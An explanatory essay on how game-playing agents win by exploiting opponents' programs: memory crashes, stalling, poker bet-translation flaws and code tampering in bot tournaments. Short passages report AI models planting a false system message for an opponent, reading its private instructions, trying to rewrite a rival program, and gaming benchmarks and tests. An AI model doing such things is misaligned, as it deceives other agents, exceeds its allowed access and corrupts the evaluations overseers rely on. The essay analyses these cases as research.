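# How AI agents win by exploiting their opponents' programs instead of playing better

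## The game and the program that plays it

When two computer programs play each other at chess, poker or a strategy game, one can win without being the better player. It may make a legal move that crashes the other program, force it to use up its thinking time, or steer toward positions that it handles badly for reasons a human player would not recognise. Such wins have occurred in student tournaments, in evolutionary simulations and in matches against Go programs far stronger than any human. More recently, they have occurred in games involving large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

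An implementation exploit is a way of winning that depends on a fault in how the opponent is built and would fail against an equally strong opponent without that fault. The implementation is everything that does the playing: the program, any neural network inside it, its memory and its time budget. One can test for an exploit by replacing the opponent with one that plays equally well but lacks the fault, and checking whether the advantage disappears.

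### Agents, policies and best responses

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, here usually winning. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In a simple bot (a program entered in a game competition), the policy may be a few hundred handwritten lines of code. In many recent systems it is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers tuned by a training process. A common one is reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives a reward, and the process shifts the policy toward whatever earned more. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. If a win earns one, everything else earns zero and the discount is negligible, this expected sum is the win rate.

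Once there is an opponent, the value of a policy depends on whom it meets. The best response to an opponent's strategy σ is the strategy that scores highest against it:

BR(σ) = the π that maximises u(π, σ),

where u is the payoff. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which wins every round and would itself lose every round to scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors that means choosing at random with equal odds. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this: how much a best response can win against it, beyond what the strategy concedes in equilibrium. With payoffs of plus and minus one, "always rock" has an exploitability of one per round and the random strategy has an exploitability of zero.

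In self-play, an agent gets the opponents it needs for training by playing current or past copies of itself. This method produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole position. In games with hidden cards, or with payoffs that are not strictly opposed, the strategies can cycle without settling, and the resulting policy may be easy to exploit. The guarantee also assumes idealised learning, so it does not cover a real Go program, which is a finite network trained for a finite time.

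### Abstract game and played game

The formulas above describe the abstract game, in which the payoff depends only on the players' strategies. Its players never run out of memory or misread the board. Traditional game theory also treats their computation as "costless", as Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass observe in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008).

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the same idealisation with a character called Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can directly alter his mind. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same parts as everything else in it. The paper is about the theory of rational agency, but the comparison fits a bot tournament well. Game theory treats each bot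 like Alexei, but the bots are in Emmy's position because the tournament computer runs each one as a process with memory and a clock that things outside it can disturb.

The played game is what happens on that computer, so its result depends on crashes, timeouts and misread inputs as well as on moves. Competition rules cover some of these failures, which are not part of the abstract game. For microRTS, a small real-time strategy game of bases and workers used in AI research, the AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) give each bot 100 milliseconds of computation per game cycle, disqualify bots that consistently run over, and score a crash as a loss.

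A player can win because the opponent's program fails, even when nobody has attacked it. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform staged a chess tournament between LLMs in which a model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Pedro Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that Kimi K2 lost all four games to OpenAI's o3 this way, none of them lasting more than eight moves. In some games Kimi K2 knew where the pieces were but got their movements wrong, and in others it misread the position. Because every game ended in an early forfeit, the 4–0 score gives very little information about how well o3 plays chess.

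Game theorists have partly formalised the played game. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model, players choose a simple automaton instead of a strategy, and their payoff falls as the automaton becomes more complex. Halpern and Pass generalised this to "machine games", which they develop further in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). Each player picks a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the payoff depends on the moves and on things like the machine's running time or memory use. In the 2008 version, a player's payoff may also depend on the complexity of the other players' machines. This scheme can represent a tournament clock by assigning a loss to any machine that runs past the limit. An agent can then benefit from positions that make its opponent compute for longer. The scheme fits program failures less well, because a Turing machine, unlike a real bot, has unlimited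 memory and runs exactly as specified.

### What the win rate leaves out

Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximise its expected win rate against one particular opponent. Each game returns a single fact, won or not won, and a win by forfeit returns the same fact as a win by good play. The quantity under optimisation is therefore a sum of two parts:

win rate = P(crash) + P(no crash) × P(win, given no crash),

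where a crash means that the opponent's program fails and forfeits. Nothing in the objective says which part should grow.

Take an invented case. By playing well, the agent wins 50% of its games. There is also a strange opening move, legal but wasteful, which crashes the opponent 30% of the time. When the opponent survives, the wasted move leaves the agent with only a 45% chance. Its overall win rate with the strange move is

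0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.615,

or 61.5%. The agent plays worse by any chess or Go teacher's standard and wins 11.5 percentage points more often. If it uses the move in a fraction q of its games, its win rate is 0.50 + 0.115q, which rises steadily with q, so any method that follows the win rate upward will end with the agent playing the move every time. The crash need not even be common. With these numbers the move pays as soon as it crashes the opponent in more than one game in eleven, about 9%.

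The same agent drops to 45% against a repaired version of the opponent's program that plays the same way. This is the substitution test from the definition, and its result here is unambiguous. Without the test, there would be only the results against the original opponent, and the agent would look like a clear improvement on its predecessor.

The agent can find the move that crashes its opponent without knowing what a crash is or that the opponent is a program. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the variants that score well and mutates them, would find the move just as reinforcement learning would, provided some variant happened to try it.

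### Faults as unintended machines

Security researchers have more exact terms for programs that go wrong under hostile input. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory* describes an exploit as making a system behave against its builders' intent "repeatedly and reliably". Kimi K2's illegal moves don't fit this description, because they were unreliable play and o3 did nothing to cause them. Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) gives the fullest formal account.

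Dullien models the software that the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a rule for which state each input leads to. The real program emulates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer that can be in vastly more states than the design calls for. Some of those states correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. The remaining states have no meaning in the design, and Dullien calls them weird states.

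A program in a weird state may keep running, applying its ordinary steps to data they do not suit. Outside inputs then control a machine that nobody designed, the "weird machine" of the title. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that works as a program for this machine and breaks a security property that the intended machine had. This is why Dullien says that "sending input is the same thing as programming". He holds that an attacker with enough time to prepare will find most programs exploitable, including very small ones.

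Dullien's worked example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. He writes one version that keeps the pairs in a flat table and another that keeps them in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next. He then gives the attacker an unrealistic power, to flip one bit of the program's memory at a moment of the attacker's choosing. In the linked-list version, one flip lets the attacker extract someone else's secret. Dullien proves that the flip gains the attacker essentially nothing against the flat table, since an attacker without it could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra ordinary exchanges. The proof covers only a toy program and one kind of attacker. Still, both versions implement the same abstract machine and only one is exploitable, so the weakness cannot be in the abstract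 machine.

This translates fairly directly to games. The intended machine is a player that answers every legal move with a legal move within the time limit, and the opponent's moves are its inputs. A tournament opponent has an easier task than Dullien's attacker, because it only needs to stop the program, not steer it after it enters a weird state. Dullien recommends protections that detect a corrupted state and quickly shut the program down. These keep a password safe, but they forfeit the match if a crash counts as a loss.

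### Where the faults are, and what makes them easy to find

The simplest target is an opponent's limited memory or processing power. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class tournament in which an evolved tic-tac-toe player won many games because its moves made rival programs run out of memory. Both bots in a microRTS match run on the same computer, so the rules require each to stop all background work when its turn ends. Otherwise, one bot could deprive the other of processing power.

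Another weak point is input handling, the layer that turns raw signals into the observations a policy acts on. In robot football, RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2025* forbid robots to jam their opponents' communications or sensors, and forbid teams and spectators to imitate the referee's whistle to confuse the robots. For an LLM the input is text, and the corresponding attack is prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while playing a bargaining game, planned to plant a false system message where its opponent would read it.

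An agent with access to its opponent's files can attack the running program. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports that some language models playing tic-tac-toe tried to rewrite a perfect opponent so that it would stop making moves. The published examples come from runs with prompts labelled "creative" and "evil", so they are limited evidence of how the models behave under neutral instructions.

Even when its code works as intended, a learned policy can misjudge positions unlike those it met in training. The superhuman Go program KataGo lost to much weaker attackers for this reason. Such an attacker is called an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular opponent through ordinary actions in the environment they share.

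Finding such faults does not take much intelligence. An evolutionary algorithm with no concept of memory produced the 1997 player, and the set-up helped it. A game with a wide range of legal moves contains many inputs that the opponent's author never thought to test. A wide range also makes any single bad input harder to hit by chance, so it helps most when a whole region of moves triggers the fault. The scoring matters just as much. If the organisers replayed crashed games instead of awarding them, the strange move in the invented example would be worth 45% and training would drop it.

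A fixed opponent makes the attacker's problem much easier. The attacker can treat the opponent as part of the environment, which turns a multi-player game into an ordinary one-agent learning problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained attackers against frozen versions of an agent called Solly, and a compact network was enough for the task. Solly had learned by self-play, and its later versions were harder to exploit than earlier ones. That is encouraging, but a trained attacker gives only an estimate of exploitability, and a stronger search might find more weaknesses.

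Trials also have to be quick. With a hundred games for each opening, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so an 11.5-point advantage is hard to detect. A thousand games each reduces the error to about two points. A human player would rarely play that many, but a simulator may finish them in about an hour.

### Ordinary play, broken worlds and broken judges

Much behaviour that looks underhand is part of the abstract game. Bluffing in poker works on the opponent's beliefs about cards that the rules deliberately hide. Studying an opponent is legitimate too. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which announces a poker contest for LLMs, describes the task as inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their playing styles. *RevengeBench* (2026) goes further by giving a model its opponent's strategy, reconstructed from observed behaviour, to use in writing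 a bot. The prompt includes the advice that a sound bot with some allowance for the opponent's tendencies "will outperform a fragile exploit". A bot that learns its rival always attacks early, and so defends early, has found a best response to the strategy of a program that is working correctly.

Other exploits need no opponent. Some rely on faults in the simulated world, which would work against any rival. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in simulated water during the 1990s, got swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in coarse steps, and the errors that built up during fast movement pushed the creatures forward. Other exploits rely on faults in the scoring. In an experiment on automatic program repair, one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the test gave it and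 its peers perfect scores. The problem is widespread. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that simple exploits could earn near-perfect scores on nine of them without doing the tasks.

Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. In the bargaining game from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also read its opponent's private instructions and learned the lowest sum the opponent needed. By the substitution test, this is a fault in the environment, which left the file open and would have exposed any opponent's secret. The planted message would fail against an opponent that ignored it, so its success depends partly on the opponent's design.

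People dispute whether an implementation exploit is cheating, partly because they disagree about what competitions are for. If the rules permit the move and score a crash as a loss, the organisers have defined a game in which crashing the opponent wins, and a bot that cannot survive legal input is a bad bot. Organisers who want to measure strategy disagree. The microRTS rules disqualify anyone who exploits unreported bugs and state that the goal is "to advance science, not to win". That rule concerns bugs in microRTS itself, and it is less clear how it applies to a legal move that happens to crash a rival's bot.

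Flaws are also hard to define, and better rules would not change that. Dullien points out that nobody can define a flaw without some idea of the flawless version. That is easy enough for a hand-written bot, since no programmer intends a crash. But a neural network has no specification beyond "play well", and every policy short of equilibrium loses to something. Whether a loss shows a blind spot or a strategic weakness is therefore a judgement of degree, based on how narrow the failure is and how badly it fits the rest of the network's play.

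In some games, the rules allow players to attack the opponent's code. In Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, programs try to destroy each other in shared memory. Open-source games are less destructive. Each player submits a program that may read the other's program before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had language models play these games. The transparency can make cooperation stable, because a program can choose to cooperate only with programs whose code shows that they will cooperate back. It also encourages deception. Models instructed to deceive wrote programs containing feints, but did not do substantially better than their opponents.

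## Legal moves that an opponent's program cannot handle

In 1997, an evolved tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponent with a legal opening move. It was a final project for a graduate class in artificial intelligence that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves and replies, but one student instead evolved a neural network, which placed its first mark extremely far away.

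### A board that grew until memory ran out

The student had adapted SANE, a method of evolving neural networks that earlier work had applied to the board game Othello. Othello has 64 squares, so a network for it can have one output per square and cannot choose a square that does not exist. An infinite board has too many squares for that design. Lehman and colleagues explain that the student's network encoded its move with units that have an exponential activation function, which let it express a very broad range of coordinates. The exponential function rises from 148 at an input of 5 to 22,026 at an input of 10, so a modest mutation in the network's weights could move a mark from near the other pieces to somewhere no human player would consider.

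The rival programs enlarged their stored boards whenever a move fell outside them. If a program stores a full square grid with one byte per cell, a mark 22,000 cells away in both directions requires about 484 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997, and a mark ten times as far away requires a hundred times as much memory. The programs ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A program that stored only a list of the occupied cells would have needed just a few extra bytes. The evolved player presumably stored its own board in a similarly compact way, since it did not crash on its own moves.

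A forfeit counted as a win, so networks whose first mark landed far enough out won almost at once and left more descendants. Lehman and colleagues don't say which programs the networks faced during evolution, but some of those programs must have crashed, or selection would not have favored such distant marks. People later worked out why the networks had won.

Every empty cell on an infinite board is a legal move, so the network broke no rule. But against an equally strong opponent with better storage, the distant mark would contribute nothing to a row of five and would in effect give the opponent the first move. The move is therefore a very clear case of an implementation exploit under the substitution test.

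The evidence for this story is thin. It takes up one paragraph, which does not name the student or give the number of entries, games or crashes. Lehman and colleagues requested anecdotes through researchers' mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, looking for surprising ones. They describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked, and Miikkulainen is a co-author, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. But the story is not evidence of how often evolved players do this.

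### Making the opponent run out of time

Time is also a limited resource, and a program can waste it by doing nothing. In another of the anecdotes, researchers evolving repairs for faulty software limited the processor time each candidate could use. Evolution produced candidates that slept forever, which met the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. In a contest where one program waits for another, a program can hurt its opponent by idling in the same way.

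In 2013, the web forum LessWrong hosted such a contest, an open-source version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each entrant submitted one program in the language Scheme. Every pair of programs met once, and each program received the other's source code as input and had ten seconds to answer "cooperate" or "defect". The organiser banned reading files and using the network but allowed random numbers, clocks and parallel threads.

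A program could also run its opponent's code to predict its move. If two programs each do this before answering, every simulation contains another and neither program finishes, even if both were written to cooperate. Before the deadline, commenters discussed a remedy in which a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent's simulated move. Two such programs stop after an average of 1/ε levels of simulation, or ten levels if ε is 0.1.

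The organiser had considered deliberate stalling. If a program crashed, timed out or returned anything other than the two permitted answers, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. A program therefore never scored higher by failing than by defecting, and it gained no points by making its opponent fail. For example, when both programs defected, each got one point. If one defected and the other timed out, the defector still got one point and the other got zero.

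One commenter pointed out before the deadline that this still left an incentive to take points from rivals. The prize went to the program with the highest total, so lowering a rival's score helped even if it added nothing to your own. The organiser agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small among many entries. He also thought that a program that examined its opponent closely enough to fall for such a trick would probably be written to seek mutual cooperation, which is worth more than a rival's lost point.

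At least one of the 21 entries tried this. It cooperated with a program that always cooperates, and against the rest it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it once had about a second left to answer, and one that ran it twice lost by running out of time. Its programmer later wrote that anyone who ran the program more than once would discover that it defected and would defect in return, so he might as well lower their score by a point.

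The delay worked against at least one rival, which normally ran its opponent twice against a disguised defector before deciding. At nine seconds per run, this took eighteen seconds, and the rival's author had not had time to add safeguards. Several other entries ran a timer alongside the simulation and defected if it took too long, so the delay gained nothing against them.

In the official results, the top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, though the winner favored defecting. The slow program scored 33 and tied for seventh. But with one round per pairing and so much randomness, these scores are very noisy. For example, three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A forum member later reran the tournament 100 times, and the slow program came first with an average of 37.08, while the official winner averaged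 34.95.

Defecting against a field with many careless cooperators, rather than the delay, probably explains most of the slow program's score. An entry that had defected in every official match and did not depend on stalling came second in the reruns with 36.15, probably for mostly the same reason. The delay may even have lost the slow program points. The rival that timed out had cooperated with the entry that always defected, so if the slow program had answered promptly, it might have collected the full reward for defecting against a cooperator instead of one point.

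Readers described other stalling bots in the comments, but none of these played. One reader proposed a program that would use up nearly all of its ten seconds before defecting, then admitted that he had misread the payoffs. Another had considered a bot that would loop forever whenever the opposing code was suspiciously short, reasoning that a larger program was probably simulating it.

The argument over fairness was brief and rather good-humoured. One side held that anyone whose program runs unknown code without a timer has only themselves to blame. Someone imagined a bot that would stall against everyone except a secret ally, and maintained that anything the letter of the rules allowed was fair. Another person replied that the limit of one entry per person probably existed to prevent such collusion. A more basic complaint was that the prisoner's dilemma is interesting because both players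 can gain together, but a prize for a single winner turns each match partly into a fight over rank. If that is right, the scoring caused the stalling as much as poor sportsmanship did.

The time limit was hard to enforce. When the organiser tested an automatic cut-off with a program that looped forever, a ten-second limit took about eighteen seconds to take effect, so he decided to watch the clock and stop programs by hand. The following year's tournament reduced the penalty for running over and let programs run one another without seeing the source code. Running a rival's code can also expose a program to tampering, as happened in a later contest called the Darwin Game. Some inputs make language models compute for longer, much as the slow bot delayed the programs that read it.

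### Bets that a poker program misreads

Some legal moves cause a program to respond to a different move from the one its opponent made, without crashing it or slowing it down. Poker researchers have measured this failure far more carefully than anyone has measured the crashes in Austin or the timeouts on LessWrong.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players hold two private cards each, share up to five public ones and may bet any amount up to all their chips. The range of possible bets makes the game very large. In 2009 Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, put the size of the two-player game at about 10^71, while the best algorithms could solve games of about 10^12. Developers therefore solved a smaller game and played its solution in the real one. A common choice left each player four options: fold, call, bet an amount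 equal to the pot, or bet all their remaining chips ("all-in"). A real opponent could bet other amounts, such as one and a half times the pot, so the program needed a rule for treating each unfamiliar bet as a familiar one, which is called action translation.

Mistakes in translation are expensive because the right response depends on the size of the bet. Suppose the pot holds 1 and the opponent bets x. A caller pays x for a share of a final pot of 1 + 2x. Ignoring any later betting, the call breaks even when the caller's equity, meaning the fraction of the final pot it can expect to win, is

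x / (1 + 2x).

With a pot of 1, a player needs at least 33% equity to call a bet of 1 and 41% to call a bet of 2.4. A program that treats 2.4 as 1 will call with every hand whose equity is between 33% and 41%, when it should fold them all. With 35% equity, for example, the call costs 2.4 and returns 0.35 × 5.8 = 2.03 on average, a loss of 37% of the original pot. The program calculates that the same call costs 1 and returns 1.05.

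The usual rule at the time, which Schnizlein and colleagues call hard translation, assigned each bet to the known bet closest to it in ratio. Under this rule, the boundary between a pot-sized bet p and an all-in bet a is √(p × a). If the pot holds 10 chips and the players have 1,000 each, the boundary is 100 chips. The program therefore treats a bet of 99, nearly ten times the pot, as a bet of 10.

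An opponent that has found the boundary can choose any bet size on one side of it and get the same response. It can bet large with strong hands and small with weak ones, and the program can't tell these bets apart. Programs also simplify their cards by treating similar hands as one, but this is much harder to exploit because no player can choose which cards come next. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a way to estimate an opponent's translation rule accurately within 100 hands, so keeping the rule secret gives little protection.

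### How much the misreading cost

The experiment was close to a controlled version of the substitution test. Schnizlein and colleagues gave two programs the same solution to the simplified game, so that they differed only in how they translated bets. One used hard translation. The other used soft translation, the paper's proposed repair, which picks one of the two nearest known bets at random and favours the closer one. Each program played the same opponents, with ten matches of 500,000 hands per opponent, dealt twice with the seats exchanged to reduce luck. The blinds (compulsory opening bets) were $1 and $2, and each player started every hand with $1,000.

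| Opponent | Won per hand from hard translation | Won per hand from randomised translation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploits bet sizes and ignores its own cards | $27.01 | −$5.66 |
| Plays the program's own strategy, with larger bets on strong hands | $5.42 | $1.50 |
| The same, with larger bets on weak hands | −$5.16 | −$0.95 |
| Ordinary strategy built around bets of 75% of the pot | $0.01 | $0.07 |
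| Ordinary strategy built around bets of 125% of the pot | −$0.01 | −$0.02 |

The first opponent never looks at its cards, so it cannot be playing poker well in any ordinary sense. It makes the real pot much larger than the pot in its victim's records and then makes a very large bet. The bet looks far too large for the recorded pot, and the victim folds too often. For comparison, the winner of the previous year's computer poker competition, which used hard translation, had beaten the runner-up by 22 cents a hand. The victim was not a weak program either, since a strategy based on the same simplification of the cards beat every entrant when the researchers reran the 2007 competition.

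The second and third opponents are perhaps more informative because they use the victim's own strategy and change only their bet sizes, within a range that the victim treats as the same bet. One chose sizes sensibly and won $5.42 a hand, while the other reversed those choices and lost almost as much. Card skill can't explain the difference because it was the same on both sides.

Hard translation lost nothing measurable against the two ordinary strategies, even though their bets were also missing from the program's list. A developer who tested only against such opponents would have missed the fault. The randomised rule did slightly worse against the 75% bettor. Schnizlein and colleagues count this as a drawback of the repair, but the six-cent gap is barely larger than the spread between matches.

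These results cover only opponents that the researchers thought of. To find the worst case, they turned to Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, for which a computer can calculate the exact best response. They tested eight sets of permitted bets in both seats, and in all 16 comparisons a best response won less from the randomised version, by 9% to 59%. With the same four options as in the large game, the program's loss fell from $1.44 to $0.92 a hand in one seat, but only from $1.04 to $0.93 in the other. That is a real improvement in a game where each player starts with $12, but a knowledgeable opponent would still do very well. Adding more bet sizes didn't reliably reduce losses. When the program could also handle a bet of twice the pot, its losses fell in one seat and rose in the other.

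### A better rule for guessing

A program that has to treat a bet as a different action needs a rule for how often to choose each alternative. In *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), Ganzfried and Sandholm criticised the existing rules as heuristics without theoretical justification and showed that they were highly exploitable. They derived their own rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, from the exact solutions of simplified poker games.

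The idea is easiest to see in a game with a single bet, made by a player who holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. A bluff of x wins the pot of 1 if the other player folds and loses x if that player calls. Bluffing breaks even when the caller calls 1/(1 + x) of the time, so that is how often the caller should call. Now suppose the program has responses only for a smaller bet A and a larger bet B. It can still call at the right overall rate if it reads x as A with a probability f that satisfies

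f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) = 1/(1 + x).

Solving for f gives the mapping:

f = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

In the earlier example of a bet of 2.4, with known bets of 1 and 10, the caller should call 29% of the time. Hard translation always treats the bet as 1 and calls 50% of the time, so an opponent can profit by betting only winning hands. The 2009 randomised rule treats the bet as 1 about 69% of the time and calls 37% of the time. The pseudo-harmonic mapping treats it as 1 about half the time and calls the correct 29% of the time.

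Full-scale poker has more than one bet and many grades of hand, so this exactness does not carry over. Ganzfried and Sandholm still found significantly lower exploitability with the new rule than with earlier mappings, and the rule performed competitively against programs from the 2012 computer poker competition. They also found that a program can sometimes improve when its developers include poor bets in the simplified game and leave out the best ones. A developer therefore cannot assume that the gaps will be harmless if the simplified game includes the bets that good players make.

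Translation that is right on average can still go badly wrong in a particular hand. In spring 2015 a program called Claudico, which used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in Pittsburgh. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, a margin significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, describes two hands that it misplayed because of translation.

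In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in about half of its 20,000 chips. It needed roughly a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against the hand its opponent held. The mapping had treated an earlier raise as a smaller one, and the strategy Claudico looked up was for a situation where it had put in around 7,000 chips, not close to 10,000. In the other hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's list. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand with three quarters of its chips already in the pot.

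The two hands show why a better formula was not enough, though two hands out of 80,000 do not explain the result of the match, and both errors can happen without an opponent trying to cause them. Ganzfried argues that any list short enough to solve within the available time and memory will have wide gaps, and that a bet in a gap leaves the program with a false record of the pot, which can also distort its later decisions. He calls this the off-tree problem, because the hand has left the tree of positions the program prepared for. Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to return to the tree by making a bet solely to bring the real pot into line with the recorded one.

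### Solving the position that arises

Later programs avoid much of the guessing by calculating during the hand. Claudico already did this in the final betting round, and Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, told Ganzfried he thought that round was the strongest part of its play. From the third betting round onward, Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, answered each opposing bet by calculating a new strategy for the rest of the hand, using the bet's actual size. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), which describes the technique, compared several versions of it with the pseudo-harmonic mapping in a reduced form of hold'em, and all of them were substantially less exploitable than the mapping.

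This requires computation during play, when time is limited. *Depth-limited* solving reduces the computation by stopping before the end of the hand and estimating what the remaining play is worth, while letting the opponent choose among several ways of continuing. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested this on a bet of three quarters of the pot that the precomputed strategy had left out. Solving that position to the end would have involved a game about 10,000 times larger, yet the depth-limited solution was nearly as good. Exploitability fell as the opponent was given more continuations to choose from.

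The estimates can then introduce errors of their own. The program in *DeepStack* (2017) also recalculates as it plays and uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions it does not search. The paper proves a limit on how exploitable the program's initial strategy can be. One part of that limit shrinks as the program runs more solving iterations, but the other is proportional to the error in the estimates, so more iterations do not remove it.

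## Tampering with an opponent's program, and how tournaments prevent it

A legal move affects an opponent's program only through the game. Some tournaments run every entry inside one process (a single running program with its own region of memory), which can allow more direct interference. The operating system keeps separate processes out of each other's memory but does not separate two bots inside the same process, so either bot may be able to find the other and call or rewrite its functions.

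*Cheating at Rock, Paper, Scissors*, the notes from a 2014 talk, describes ways a Python bot can exploit its rival's program. The bot can ask its rival for a test move and then play whatever beats it. It can also interfere with the rival's source of random numbers, or rewrite the rival so that it always plays rock. None of these methods requires skill at the game. Two copies of the cheating bot would simulate each other endlessly, as prisoner's dilemma programs can, so the speaker made the bot detect this and play at random.

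Tampering with an opponent's program spoils the result of most contests, but in Core War it is how the game is played. Coding Horror's *Core War* describes three broad strategies, in which a program fills the shared memory with copies of itself, scatters illegal instructions through it, or searches for the enemy and then writes over it.

### Beating a player that chooses at random

In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a series of newsgroup posts about a rock-paper-scissors (RoShamBo) tournament, Billings (1999) asked entrants for C code that he could paste straight into his tournament program. All the players would therefore share that program's memory and random number generator. He told entrants that manipulating the tournament program, cracking the generator or fiddling with other players' data was "not in the spirit of the competition".

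An entrant named Tim Dierks had cracked the generator anyway. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a fixed formula, and his program, Nostradamus, worked out what the generator would produce next. It scored 100% against the bot that played at random. In the abstract game, no strategy can expect to beat random play, which has an exploitability of zero. Over a 1,000-round match, the wins and losses of an opponent that couldn't predict the generator would typically differ by about 26. Nostradamus would have had no advantage against a bot with an unpredictable generator, so it clearly passes the substitution test for an implementation exploit.

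Billings took it in good humour. He kept Nostradamus out of the official event but declared it the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class, and said he might replace the generator. *Roshambo*, a history page from the International Computer Games Association, lists Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, as the official winner.

### The Darwin Game

In October 2020 the LessWrong user lsusr held a tournament in which bots could read each other's source code, as in the 2013 prisoner's dilemma contest. Most of the problems came from bots that ran their opponents' code.

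In *The Darwin Game* (2020), two paired bots each choose a whole number from 0 to 5 every turn. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each bot scores its own number. Otherwise, neither scores. A pairing lasts at least 100 turns. Every entry starts with 100 copies in a pool, and its share of all the points scored in one round becomes its share of the pool in the next, so a bot that scores 10% more points gets 10% more copies. A bot that meets a copy of itself automatically gets 2.5 points a turn.

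Two bots together score the most when their numbers add up to exactly 5. Since a bot can't play 2.5, an even split means alternating between 2 and 3, and the bots have to settle who plays 3 first. A bot can also keep playing 3 until the other switches to 2. Knowing in advance what the opponent will do helps.

The tournament had 54 bots, including some deliberately silly ones that lsusr had added. Zack M. Davis published AbstractSpyTreeBot, which ran its opponent's code to predict the opponent's moves, within a day of the announcement and a week before entries closed. An entrant called Multicore wrote a more ambitious simulator that tried every sequence of 2s and 3s it could play over the next few turns and chose the one with the best outcome. Looking n turns ahead takes 2ⁿ simulated games for every real move, or 1,024 for ten turns, so Multicore kept n small. The method also works only on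 opponents that don't use randomness, and Multicore thought only bad bots would be so predictable.

Running an opponent's code means bringing it inside your own program, and an entrant called Measure wrote MeasureBot to exploit this. When another program ran it, MeasureBot looked for the function that chose that program's moves and tried to replace it with one that always returned zero. A bot that always plays zero lets its opponent score 5 points a turn, twice as much as an even split. The copy of MeasureBot playing the real match could not detect that the attack had worked, but under its ordinary rules it played fives after a run of zeros.

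The attack worked against AbstractSpyTreeBot in Measure's own tests. After the first results came out, Measure was still asking whether it had worked in the tournament. Even a complete success would have added little to MeasureBot's score at first, because AbstractSpyTreeBot was one of 54 entries. If MeasureBot averaged 2.5 points a turn against everyone else, its first-round score would have risen by about 2%. The gain would have compounded over later rounds, but only while AbstractSpyTreeBot still had copies left.

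The same code also ran inside lsusr's own tournament program each time a match began, and lsusr's only protection was the care the attacker had taken in writing it. According to a note in MeasureBot, the code was safe to run there as long as nothing in the tournament program had the same name as the function it was looking for.

### Fear of running other people's code

lsusr disqualified a bot for using too much computing power, and this applied to the whole entry, not only to the copy that had misbehaved. Three people asked what would happen if a bot crashed the game while simulating an opponent that contained malware. The question never had to be settled, but lsusr thought that the threat of disqualification had scared off other people who might have written simulators. Nobody counted how many. Cost discouraged at least one of them, an entrant called Taleuntum, who had planned a better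 simulator and learned that it would take years to run. lsusr also refused to write simulators for two contestants who could not program, and one of them dropped out.

Taleuntum wrote a bot that crashed bots that simulated it, though he never submitted it. lsusr named Measure as the only entrant who had deployed malware, but another entrant later commented that they had tested their bot to make sure it would get AbstractSpyTreeBot disqualified if both survived long enough. AbstractSpyTreeBot had a bug that made it crash on some ordinary code, and this entrant had asked allies to avoid such code so that the crash would not come too early.

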